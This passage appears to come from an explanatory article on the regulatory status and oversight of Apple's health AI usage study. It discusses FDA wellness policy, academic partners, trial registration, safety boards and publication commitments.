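A single conversation with a chatbot can fall under all four rows. The third row also fits chatbots only loosely, because the FDA wrote that policy for simple symptom checkers, not for software that can discuss any symptom in any words.

Apple's statement that the app is not meant to diagnose or treat is evidence of intended use but not conclusive, because the FDA can also consider how a company designs and advertises a product. If the app regularly told people which disease their lab results pointed to and what to take for it, the disclaimer would not make it merely a source of general information. Apple has not said whether it consulted the FDA.

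The line could also affect how the app words its warnings. For wellness products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, *General Wellness* allows a notice that seeing a professional may help, if the notice does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. If Apple followed the same approach, its guardrail could suggest contacting a provider. A participant with a racing heart who has just fainted would benefit more from being told that this may be a dangerous heart rhythm and that they should go to an emergency department, but that sounds much more like a diagnosis.

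### Who worked on Apple's earlier studies

Apple's best-known health studies each had a university or teaching hospital as a partner.

| Study | Began | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | 2017 | Stanford University |
| Apple Hearing Study | 2019 | University of Michigan |
| Apple Heart & Movement Study | 2019 | Brigham and Women's Hospital, American Heart Association |
| Apple Health Study | 2025 | Brigham and Women's Hospital |
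| Apple Health AI Usage Study | 2026 | OpenEvidence |

OpenEvidence supplies the answers that the study will assess, so it cannot be as independent as Stanford or Brigham. Apple quotes Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, in its announcement, but does not describe him as an investigator or his university as a partner. Apple may have unannounced academic collaborators.

The earlier studies also have public registry entries. MedPath, a site that republishes such entries, lists Apple as the sponsor of the Heart & Movement Study, MacRae as its principal investigator, and the number of participants with chronic disease events as its main outcome. DataLookout, a similar site, lists the American Heart Association as a collaborator. A copy of the 2025 study's record on Syfrah describes a five-year observational study with investigators at Brigham and at MCRA, a firm that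 runs trials for device makers.

CenterWatch's *Apple Health Study* adds two reference numbers for the 2025 study, Pro00081895 and 2024P003608. The first resembles the numbers used by Advarra, a commercial IRB that approved the Heart & Movement Study, and the second resembles those used by Brigham's parent organisation. The listing does not explain the numbers, so their origin is an educated guess. A journalist could check it by emailing both organisations, but the AI study provides no such numbers to follow up.

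A study with an academic partner can still be tied to Apple's commercial plans. Apple says the Heart Study led to the irregular rhythm notification on its watch. The FDA authorised that feature in September 2018 after seeing some of the study's data, and Apple released it in December, 11 months before the full results appeared in a journal.

### What more outside oversight would add

An academic partner would give the study a named researcher whose career does not depend on Apple. The university could also insist on a contract that lets its researchers publish without Apple's approval. But a professor who advises Apple and never sees the raw data would provide little independent oversight.

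A published analysis plan would stop Apple from choosing its main result after seeing the data. Suppose Apple tests 20 unrelated effects of the app, none of them real, with a 5% chance of a false positive on each test. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, regardless of how many people Apple recruits.

Evidence from heart trials suggests that making a study's plan public in advance affects the results reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 large US government-funded trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Ordinary treatment and other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

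Registration also affects where Apple can publish. Leading medical journals generally refuse to publish a trial unless researchers registered it before the first participant joined. A survey of app users might not count as a trial, but a study that gives people different versions of an app and measures their health probably would. If Apple has not registered its study and later adds such a comparison, it may have trouble publishing the results in those journals.

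A safety board is a group of outside experts who examine results while a study is running and can recommend stopping it. Survey research rarely needs one, but the case is stronger here because the app could give the same dangerous advice to thousands of people before anyone published a result. For example, Apple could agree in advance to pause answers on a topic if two physicians independently found that the app had told someone to stay at home during an emergency. The board would depend on physicians regularly reviewing a sample of answers.

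Apple plans to make the findings broadly available, according to Inquisitr. The commitment is welcome but loose, because a blog post about the favourable findings would satisfy it. A firmer promise would set a deadline and cover every main outcome, whatever the result. Trials often miss even legal deadlines. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found in *The Lancet* that only 41% of 4,209 trials covered by a US reporting law had posted their results on time.

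There is a reasonable case that internal review is enough. Participants are consenting adults who could ask ChatGPT the same questions without an ethics committee. Apple's engineers know the system better than an outside board would, and they can fix a dangerous answer in hours, while a board may take weeks to approve a change. Facebook built an internal review process after criticism of its 2012 experiment. Jackman and Kanerva, who worked there, defended the process in *Evolving the IRB* (2016) as better suited to a company's pace and products.

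These arguments are strongest for day-to-day safety, where speed matters and Apple has a strong incentive to avoid hurting its customers, but they are much weaker for publication. If the study finds that people trust the app's wrong answers as much as its right ones, Apple's internal reviewers would be deciding whether to release a result that could damage their employer's next product. Registering the main outcomes and committing to a publication date would address this conflict of interest without slowing safety fixes.
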